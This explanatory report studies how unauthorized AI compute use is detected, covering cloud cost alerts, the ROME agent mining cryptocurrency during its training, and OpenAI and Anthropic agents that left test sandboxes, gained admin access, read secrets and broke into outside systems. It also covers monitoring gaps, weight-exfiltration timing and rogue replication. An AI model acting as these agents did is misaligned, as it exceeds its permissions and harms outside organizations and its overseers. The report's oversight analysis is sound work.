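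The FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Detection at Multi-Million Dollar Cloud Spend Scale* shows how spending can be hard to notice in a large account. (FinOps means managing cloud costs.) Engineers at a multinational pharmaceutical company started three very large servers in Sydney to test databases, which together cost over $3,000 a day, or about $98,000 a month. The company's monthly cloud bill was more than $3.5 million. The foundation calls this a 2% increase, though its figures work out to about 2.8%.

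The company had also just bought a discount plan for other machines, and the savings roughly cancelled out the cost of the new servers, so the total barely changed. Machine-learning alerts still caught the servers the same day. The team that manages cloud costs checked with the engineers, who didn't need so much computing power.

This case was easy to resolve because no one had stolen anything and the people responsible could answer the question. It still shows that good cost monitoring can find a small increase in a large bill within a day. Detection depends heavily on how finely the monitoring divides the bill. AWS warns that if spending on one service rises while spending on another falls by the same amount, a monitor that tracks the account's total will miss the change, but one that tracks each service separately will catch it.

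At the November machine's price, $98,000 a month would rent four of those machines, or 32 chips. That is enough to run copies of many models but far too little for a training run of 10^26 operations, since 32 H100s would complete only about 0.03% of the work in a month. A run on 10,000 chips would cost $360,000 to $720,000 a day at the prices assumed earlier, and within ten days it would exceed the pharmaceutical company's entire monthly bill. The bill would reveal a run that size, as the mining cases also suggested, but probably not the use of a copied model.

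### Limits that work without an alarm

Quotas limit the theft of AI access just as they limit mining. Brucato's 2024 estimate of the worst case uses Amazon's quota for Anthropic's Claude 2 model, which let an account process up to 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. A thief who used the full quota in four of Amazon's regions would cost the victim $46,080 a day.

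The most a victim can lose is this daily maximum multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the theft. At the same rate, a 60-hour delay would cost $115,200. Halving the quota would save as much as responding twice as fast, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding an alert. But a lower quota also limits the customer's own use. Brucato points out that a thief who uses up the quota can also lock the company out of its own models.

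Quotas on chips work in the same way. A shortage can too, but companies can't rely on one. The November intruder didn't get the larger GPU machines because Amazon had run out. Brucato and Clark recommend a policy that allows only approved types of machine and approved models, which applies whatever permissions an intruder has gained inside an account. The November intruder had administrator rights in one of the company's accounts but failed to get into the account that managed the others, so a policy set there would probably have stayed in force.

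Approval forms are a weaker safeguard. In 2024 Amazon's customers had to request access to a model before using it, but Brucato found that approval usually came quickly and called the step a speed bump. The November intruder accepted the agreement that some Claude models required.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a spending cap that pauses a service once its estimated cost for the month passes an amount the customer has chosen. Google also sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, so it also serves as an alarm. Because caps use estimated costs, they can take effect before the bill is ready, and Nambi says that caps on AI services do so within minutes. Google still warns that enforcement isn't instant and charges the customer for any overrun.

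These caps protect hosted models much better than they protect chips. Each cap covers one service in one project, and the four eligible services don't include ordinary rented servers. A cap also doesn't stop machines that are already running, so it would not end a training run on stolen GPU machines. Caps reset on the first of each month, when the paused service starts again. If nobody has replaced the stolen key by then, the thief can spend another month's budget.

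A company whose product depends on an AI model has good reason to set its cap high, because reaching the cap would cut off its customers along with the thief. A cap or quota also limits the loss only in the account it covers. The group that Microsoft sued had keys from several companies, so it could have switched to another account when one reached its limit.

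## An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during its own training

Unauthorized mining can also start inside an AI lab, without an intruder or a stolen key. A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba found that ROME, an AI agent it was training, had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to.

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long technical paper mostly about building and training agents, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. They give the order of events but hardly any numbers.

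### What ROME was for

The team built ROME, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, to carry out long tasks, mostly in programming. Given a request, it wrote code, ran it, read the error messages and kept going until the program worked. It did this in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside.

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

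ROME earned a reward only when its work passed every test for the task. This made the reward a poor way to detect mining, because an agent that fixed a bug and also mined cryptocurrency would still pass the tests as long as the mining didn't interfere.

The team also had other ways to monitor its agents. Its sandbox software could report how much computing each running sandbox was using. When the team collected recordings of agents at work for training, software checked whether the agents' behavior fitted the task, and experts reviewed a sample for safety, among other things. But those checks came after the agents had finished, and they were meant to pick good training examples. Wang and colleagues don't credit any of these measures with finding the mining.

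### From the firewall to the agent

The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network. Others looked like mining traffic, which is easy to recognize because most miners contact known mining pools.

The team met urgently and at first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting for outgoing traffic or a break-in. That was a sensible first guess, because Alibaba Cloud's own guidance for customers treats mining as an infection. Customers look for suspicious network connections and unfamiliar programs that use a lot of processor time, then clean the machine. If the infection comes back, they back up the data and reset the system disk.

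Resetting a machine removes a hidden program, but it probably wouldn't have helped here, because the agent could have started mining again as soon as it went back to work.

The violations came back on and off over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system readings and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the researchers saw that the agent itself had started the actions that led to the traffic.

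The agent had also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. The task instructions included neither the connection nor the mining, and the tasks could be done without them.

### Why the two sets of records had to meet

The firewall alerts showed suspicious traffic leaving the training servers, but not that an agent had caused it. The agent's actions were in the training records, which nobody had a reason to search for mining. The team trained ROME on more than a million recordings of agents at work, far too many to read, so the researchers used the firewall's timestamps to find which episodes to open.

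Matching times is only a first step, because some matches will happen by chance. Suppose the agent runs code 95% of the time, and ten alerts have nothing to do with it. There is still about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten will occur while it is running code. If it runs code only half the time, the chance drops to about 1 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues don't say how many alerts they matched, or how many similar episodes passed without an alert. The model's logs are stronger evidence because they show the agent starting the actions.

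More security data would not have replaced this step. Security companies increasingly combine several signs of mining into one alert, as Amazon did after the November 2025 campaign. According to Datadog's manual page *Crypto miner process observed*, a rule combining several signals replaced the company's older single-signal alert in May 2026. Such a rule might have made the team more confident that something on its servers was mining. But the team was mistaken about who was responsible, and the evidence of who it was lay in the training logs.

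Training logs aren't enough by themselves either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses ROME to illustrate a proposal in which an agent's operator commits in advance to limits on what the agent may do, and software checks records of the agent's tool use against those limits. This check could have flagged the outside connection if a tool had recorded its destination. It would miss anything the tools didn't record, which could include the GPU use.

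ROME's developers could get both the traffic alerts and the training logs, and as the victims they had good reason to compare them. In other cases, different parties may hold the two sets of records. A cloud provider that sees suspicious traffic from a customer's servers usually can't read that customer's training logs. An honest customer can compare the records after the provider alerts it, but a customer that is secretly training a forbidden model has reason not to, and no one else has the logs.

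Software could do much of the matching. If the firewall and the training system keep the same time, and the firewall's records identify the sandbox, it could attach the agent's latest actions to every alert. The team might then have suspected the agent on the first morning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they have since built anything like this.

The team was also lucky that the agent chose mining. If it had used the same GPUs to train another model inside the cluster, the firewall might have had no forbidden traffic to flag. The remaining clue would have been heavy GPU use, which is normal on those servers.

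### The missing times

Wang and colleagues don't give the date of the incident, the number of chips, or any of the three intervals that determine how much compute was lost.

| Quantity | What the team discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | The first alerts came early one morning | When the mining began |
| Time to recognition | Violations recurred over several training runs before the team identified the agent | The number of hours, days or weeks |
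| Time to stop | Nothing | When and how the mining ended |
| Chips used | The agent diverted GPUs from training and raised costs | How many GPUs, and for how long |

The most serious gap in the team's account is how long the mining ran and how much compute it took. At the prices assumed earlier, eight chips for one hour would have cost $12 to $24, while 1,000 chips for a week would have cost about $250,000 to $500,000. The account is compatible with either, so it is unclear whether the firewall worked very well or the agent took a great deal of compute before anyone noticed or understood what was happening.

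After the first alert, recognizing what was happening probably took the longest, because the team spent at least part of several runs looking for the wrong kind of cause. Some of the runs may have overlapped, so we can't tell whether this took days. We also don't know whether the agent was still mining during the later alerts, some of which may have been about its attempts to reach the internal network.

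We also don't know whether the firewall blocked the mining traffic or only reported it. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to cut a server off from the mining pool first, which gives them time to investigate. A team that did this could keep the miner from earning anything while still believing that an outsider had broken in. The GPUs might stay busy, though, until somebody found the program and stopped it.

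The mining case would be much more useful with dates like those for a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to an outside break-in the next day.

### Teaching the agent not to do it again

The team's published response was to change the training data. The researchers first gathered the logs from the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behavior into three groups. The first was harmful actions, whether the agent came up with them itself or someone tricked it into them. The second was failures to stay within limits people had set. The third was behavior that makes an agent hard to audit, such as hiding a side goal or tampering with logs.

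The team then collected, bought and generated examples of risky situations, and built a system that inserts them into ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, changing protected system files might look like a quick way to finish. For each task, the team produced an example solution without any unsafe actions, to use in later training.

This may well make mining rarer, but Wang and colleagues don't show by how much. They publish no counts from their analysis of the logs. The paper's test results cover programming, tool use and similar skills, but don't compare unsafe behavior before and after the new training. The response also does little for detection. If a later version of the agent misused GPUs, detection would still depend on a firewall alert and on someone thinking to check the training logs.

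Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also put tighter restrictions on the model, but the researchers' paper doesn't describe any change to the sandbox or the firewall. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that ROME "was stopped", but the paper doesn't specify how or when.

### Doubts about the story

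Few people seem to have noticed the passage at first. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the paper came out in December 2025 and was revised in January. The passage drew wide attention only in March, after Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

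The press coverage adds little independent evidence because it relies on the same few paragraphs. A public OECD database has an entry on the incident, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), but an AI wrote the summary from news coverage. The entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident starts with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot.

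The agent's motive is the most disputed part. Wang and colleagues call the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of the training. In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The Block took the phrase to mean that the agent had apparently decided more money and computing power would help with its tasks. The paper quotes no reasoning by the agent that would support this reading.

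Reinforcement learning could also produce the behavior without any such plan. ROME's training rewarded the steps of a successful attempt, including steps that didn't contribute to its success. If the agent mined cryptocurrency during an attempt that passed its tests, training could have made mining slightly more likely in later attempts.

ROME may not have been the model responsible. The paper describes the mining in its section on preparing training data, in a passage that begins with the team collecting recordings of agents at work. The team used several different models for at least some of that work. But the passage also attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning and mentions records from it, which suggests that ROME was already in training. If another model did the mining, the case is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning does to an agent, though the firewall would have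 raised the same alert.

Some readers suspected that a person was behind the mining, either an employee using the agent as cover or an outsider who had planted instructions in the material it was working with. The logs are evidence against a simple break-in, because they show that the agent started the actions itself. Planted instructions are harder to rule out. The team says the task prompts contained no request for mining, but it doesn't say whether anyone checked the files and web pages the agent read.

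A post on X in March 2026, which some readers took to be a follow-up from Alibaba, gave a much milder account. In this account, a model investigating unusually high processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have a suspicious program to investigate. The post said that safety monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing left the sandbox.

It is unclear whether the account spoke for the research team or was describing the same incident. If the post and the paper describe the same incident, they conflict. In the paper, the behavior occurred outside the sandbox, and the team suspected a break-in until repeated alerts led it to the agent. The post implies that the team recognized the problem almost immediately, while the paper implies a delay across several training runs.

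## How long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice agents outside their test environments

The ROME paper gives almost no times, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published dates for their own incidents. In July 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet from test environments that should have had no access to it, and had broken into other organizations' computers.

The agents intruded on outside systems while working on tests that both labs had approved, which measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They did not carry out unauthorized training. OpenAI's agents ran their own code without permission on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for answers to the test. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had also spent a substantial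 amount of compute on reaching the internet, but it gave no figure.

The response times still matter for unauthorized computing because a lab should be able to respond faster than a cloud provider or a government. It can read its agents' logs and switch off its own machines without asking anyone.

### Fifty-five days at OpenAI

The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives these dates:

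| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI decided | Days until the July 20 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | No decision reported | 55 |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue | 23 |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage, and staff found that agents had taken over a shared internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | 15 |
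| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed security tests | 13 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None (OpenAI didn't know) | 9 to 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's own data | 3 |
| July 19 | A third alert reported unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | 1 |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs | 0 |
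| July 23 | Staff reported that the main model's whole family was shut down | Locked down the weights | |
| July 25 | | Stopped all training and inference of the main model and models derived from it | |
| July 29 | Staff found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family | Shut it down | |

OpenAI fully blocked the test 55 days after its staff first saw the forbidden internet access, 23 days after the June alert and about one day after the last alert. Before the full block, responders began stopping the runs already under way at 17:37 UTC on July 19, 5 hours 34 minutes after the last alert at 12:03.

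The delays before alerts made up very little of the 55 days. The agents first got forbidden internet access through the shared service on May 26, and the internal team noticed at around the same time. The June alert came within about 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator rights over the service. The agents' messages to one another took the longest to detect. They began on May 12, about two weeks before anyone is known to have seen them.

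Most of the delay came afterwards, while people at OpenAI had evidence of the problem but didn't stop the agents.

### What staff knew before July 19

On June 27 the responders worked out that the suspicious traffic came from an ExploitGym run, and that its agents were leaving each other messages on the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

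OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The test involved agents breaking into things, so an alert about agents probing a network may have looked like normal test activity. Amazon's customers also have to work out whether a mining alert reflects activity they intended.

The June investigation also missed that agents had gained administrator rights the evening before. OpenAI discovered this only on July 5, nine days later, while repairing the outage that the agents' heavy use had caused.

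The July 5 response was quick. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. These are the usual steps for a compromised server, and they might have been enough against an outside intruder.

But as with ROME, cleaning up the machine did not fix the cause, which was the model under test. OpenAI started testing the model again on July 7, and its agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

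The leaders in charge of the July 5 response, who were deciding whether to resume, didn't know that agents had been exchanging messages or why that mattered. But an internal team had seen the messages in May, and the on-call responders had seen them a week before the outage.

June 27 was two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI would presumably have tested the same model again later. But an investigation thorough enough to justify stopping the run would have had a better chance of finding the administrator accounts.

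The delay also affected the model. OpenAI was training it in May and June, when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the shared service. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents shared data without permission far more often towards the end of the run. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings. Rebuilding a server can't undo what a model has learned, so a slow response during training can leave the lab with a model that is harder to contain.

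OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a worried customer. On July 20, its investigators found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

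Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had part of the information, and the link became clear once they compared their evidence.

### What happened while responders worked

OpenAI responded fastest to the third alert, but by 14:43 UTC, 2 hours 40 minutes after that alert, the agents had already read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these belonged to the security tool that had raised the alert, so a longer delay could have put that tool at risk.

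At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account on the shared service. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours later and more than seven hours after they began stopping runs. Stopping a run does not always end the danger, because any accounts the agent created can still provide a way back in.

Shutting down the models took even longer. Staff reported on July 23 that all work using the main model's family had ended. OpenAI says training and inference for the main model and its derivatives ended on July 25, but doesn't explain how this fits with the earlier report. The last checkpoint, which got little use, was found on July 29.

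That is ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the computers and the whole company was involved in the response. A lab may have many saved versions of a model and many teams using them. Unless it keeps a complete list of what is running, it has to search for every running copy of a model to stop it.

### No alarm at Anthropic

At Anthropic, by contrast, no alarm went off. The company began a review on Thursday, July 23, only after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reviewers soon found test runs in which Anthropic's model Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.

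By the next day, the reviewers had identified three incidents, each involving a different outside organization. On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified the organizations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic doesn't give the exact date, so it could have taken anywhere from 84 to 113 days to notice them. Once Anthropic looked, it took one day to recognize what had happened, and it stopped the tests before it was certain.

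The agents hadn't hidden anything. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In all four runs that affected one of the organizations, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Anyone who read the records of those runs in April could have raised the alarm.

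The review covered 141,006 runs, and only six of them, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents. Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them, since even a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Software presumably did most of the sorting in July, since no team could read that many runs in two days.

When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

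In one incident, Claude uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public library of programs. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. The removal was far quicker than anything else in the Anthropic case, but nobody traced the package back to Anthropic as a result. The agent could have kept running, and Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

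Another model stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against reading too much into three incidents. The model had gone further than Anthropic would have liked before it stopped, and Anthropic did not find out until the July review.

Other labs may have similar cases in their records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

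### Hugging Face noticed within days

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The agents first extracted private information from one of its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Detection, recognition and containment together took about 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also reports that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

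| | Time to alert | Time to recognition | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A few days at most for the internet access | Nearly eight weeks | About a day to block the test; until July 29 to shut down the last checkpoint found |
| Anthropic | 84 to 113 days for the earliest incidents | One day | Stopped the tests before it had identified the incidents |
| Hugging Face | About 58 hours for all three intervals | | |

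Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of the detection. The company used a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security data. The system flagged the break-in by combining several signals, none of which revealed the intruder on its own.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time at the start because it first tried commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the records of a real attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

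Even so, in those 58 hours the agents got administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The weekend may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they didn't always do so before.

All three of OpenAI's alerts also came on a weekend, and staff investigated each one, so a shortage of people on call doesn't explain OpenAI's delay.

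A more likely explanation is that Hugging Face had an easier decision to make. It hadn't invited anyone to attack its servers, so once it recognized an attack it had no reason to let it continue. OpenAI had told its agents to attack something, so its staff had to decide whether the agents had gone too far. Hugging Face also didn't need to know who the intruder was, and it contained the agents a week before anyone established whose they were.

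### Why the warnings didn't lead to a stop

OpenAI has become more critical of its own response. In its first statement, on July 21, it said its security team had discovered the activity and didn't mention the earlier warnings. In August, it wrote in the technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that those signals should have led to an earlier response.

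OpenAI's explanation is that staff failed to escalate early signs of misbehavior. Misbehaving agents didn't fit neatly into its categories for safety or security problems, and recognizing them could take experts from several teams. It has promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

That last promise suggests that the authority to stop a run was unclear, but OpenAI doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the test and wasn't allowed to. The staff on call in June seem to have made a bad judgment, and in July leaders approved a restart without knowing what their colleagues had seen. Clearer authority to stop a run would help only if the person who has it also receives the evidence.

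OpenAI had AI monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but it didn't run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It also ran those tests without many of the safeguards used in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The test favored the monitors, because OpenAI had by then studied what the agents did and tuned its monitoring to find such behavior. The agents also wrote out their reasoning very openly, and a model that wrote down less would be harder to catch.

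OpenAI had two weeks' warning from the June 27 alert, but that wasn't enough. Another alert on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if staff had handled it differently from the first.

OpenAI partly blames the models and the test. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and those made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Agents became more likely to join in the longer they worked. A lab could use this as a simple warning sign and check on any agent that has spent an unusually long time on a problem none of its models has solved.

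In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues from a security engineer's perspective that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security operations, because OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a service that had network access and didn't plan for the isolation to fail. This fits the detection record well, since ordinary security tools raised the alerts and people responded badly to them. But it doesn't fully explain July 5, when OpenAI followed ordinary security practice quite competently and then restarted the agents that had caused the trouble.

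Anthropic also regards its case as mostly an operational failure. It says that checking for internet access before the tests and watching the logs during them could have revealed the problem sooner. It has promised to monitor test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside suppliers more strictly.

### Thirty minutes to find a reason not to stop

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects staff to pause an activity if, within 30 minutes of one of the most severe alerts, they can't establish that the alert is false. Its monitors now alert staff around the clock, and the goal is to send each alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.

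In June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. The June responders couldn't have shown that, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and an alert about agents probing a network during a hacking test might not have qualified.

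OpenAI can also now stop its models much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research work on models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, a model needs permission each time it generates output, and the system refuses the next request once someone marks a job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

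If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until it is working again. In November 2026, Control Room covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. A central record of running jobs should also make it harder to overlook a checkpoint for days, as happened in July.

If every step meets its target, OpenAI would now take about an hour from detection to shutdown: 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop. On July 19, it began stopping runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when staff don't answer an alert, and eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to require no human action.

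Such a strict rule needs a very low false-alarm rate. If a monitor had covered Anthropic's 141,006 runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would have raised about 1,410 false alerts alongside the six real cases. Checking those false alerts at half an hour each would take 705 hours. Staff under that pressure might well dismiss alerts too quickly or keep pausing legitimate research.

Using several monitors in sequence can reduce this burden. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system with four automated layers. Probes first check a model's internal calculations for warning signs, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond at the end. Presumably the checks that need less computing cover the most activity and pass on only what looks suspicious.

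OpenAI already requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. It says it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current activity inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test for the evaluation group METR that found new weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on July 21.

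### The same delays during a training run

At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A delay of 55 days would let the run finish almost four weeks before anyone responded, and a delay of 23 days would let about 80% of it finish. On 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days, and the same delays would let 19% and 8% of it finish. OpenAI's response to the July 19 alert would have been fast enough to stop the run before it finished with either number of chips.

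This response would have been slightly too slow to stop someone copying a large model. At one gigabit per second, the 2.4-terabyte file in the earlier example takes 5 hours 20 minutes to send. Even if the copying had started only when the alert went off, it would have finished 14 minutes before responders began stopping runs. A response within an hour would have stopped the transfer with at most about a fifth of the file sent.

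These comparisons assume that an alert goes off. OpenAI's three alerts came from network probing, an outage and strange use of internal accounts, rather than from the amount of computing. An employee or agent who started an unapproved training job through the lab's usual software might not trigger any of these alerts, although colleagues competing for the same chips could notice that some were unavailable.

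Anthropic's experience may be the better guide to that kind of activity. Its agents didn't have to break out of anything because they used a connection that was already open, and nobody read the records for about three months.

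## Finding a copied model that runs on other computers

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their agents as soon as they decided to, because the agents ran on the labs' own machines. When someone copies a model's weights to other computers, the lab can no longer log what the model does there or shut it down. The lab may notice the transfer, but after that somebody else has to notice that the copy is running.

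### Large files leave slowly

The weights of a leading model are much harder to steal unnoticed than a password because they take much longer to send. The largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At one byte each, these would make a file of more than 5 terabytes, which takes hours to send even over a fast connection.

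Anthropic's *activating asl3 protections* explains that the company limits how fast data can leave its network. An intruder who sends the model weights out quickly causes unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Staying below the limit takes much longer, which gives staff more time to discover the break-in some other way. Anthropic expects to lower its limits over time, until stealing the weights unnoticed is very difficult even for someone who has already compromised much of its network.

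The time needed is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. Suppose a lab caps outbound data at 10 megabits per second, an invented figure. For the 2.4-terabyte model used as an example earlier,

2.4×10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.92×10^6 seconds, or about 22 days.

The table compares this with a much smaller file and a larger one. The last column shows how many chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as the H100, a thief would need just to hold the weights.

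| File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 2 |
| 2.4 terabytes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 22 days | 30 |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 63 |

A 22-day transfer is longer than Mandiant's 14-day median for discovering an intruder, but much shorter than its 122-day median for espionage. It is also one day shorter than the time OpenAI took to block its test after the June alert. To make the transfer last 122 days, the lab would have to cap its speed at about 1.8 megabits per second.

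A lab can't keep lowering the cap, because its models' answers have to reach customers and its engineers sometimes have good reasons to move weights between data centers. It therefore needs to know which large transfers are normal. Anthropic writes that the caps forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which also improved its detection and response. That knowledge may be as useful as the delay the caps create.

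A cap also does not stop a thief from carrying out a storage drive. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the wider problem in a RAND report that Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab's weights and defined five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, and the company ran the test environment in the Anthropic incidents.)

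Anthropic presents its caps as one of several defenses against attackers other than governments. The others include controls on the software that staff computers can run and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. Stopping the most capable governments would take far more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to stop them, with strictly separated systems and hardware links that carry data in only one direction. The design uses existing technology but limits connectivity, physical access and software changes, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

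Thieves may also want a lab's research ideas. RAND pointed out in a July 2026 report that ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a bandwidth cap would not prevent. But a thief who has only the ideas still needs to train a model, and a large training run is easier to notice than a copied model that is already running.

### A copy needs few chips

A copy of the 2.4-terabyte model would fit on four servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. At the prices assumed earlier, those 32 chips would cost about $1,150 to $2,300 a day, an ordinary bill for a medium-sized software company. That is 0.3% of the daily cost of a training run on 10,000 chips.

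The work would look ordinary too. Many companies rent a few machines to run a model and answer requests, and even a very large model isn't suspicious, because some models that size are open-weight. The provider might be able to tell from telemetry that a customer is running inference, but not that the model is stolen.

Smaller models can run without a cloud provider. Nolan describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. The model ran slowly, but no provider had billing records or telemetry that could have revealed it.

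Someone is therefore more likely to notice what a copy does than the computing it uses. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents because of the break-in, without knowing whose they were. If a copy attacked companies or defrauded people, its victims could report it. If a thief used the copy privately, for example to write software, outsiders would have nothing to report.

### Could a model rent its own computers?

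Someone who steals a model can pay for chips and open a new account if a provider closes the old one. Researchers have asked whether a model could do this without human help. In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat, which Air and colleagues summarize as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The tests cover obtaining weights, money and compute, installing a copy, and keeping it running. They include simplified versions of buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

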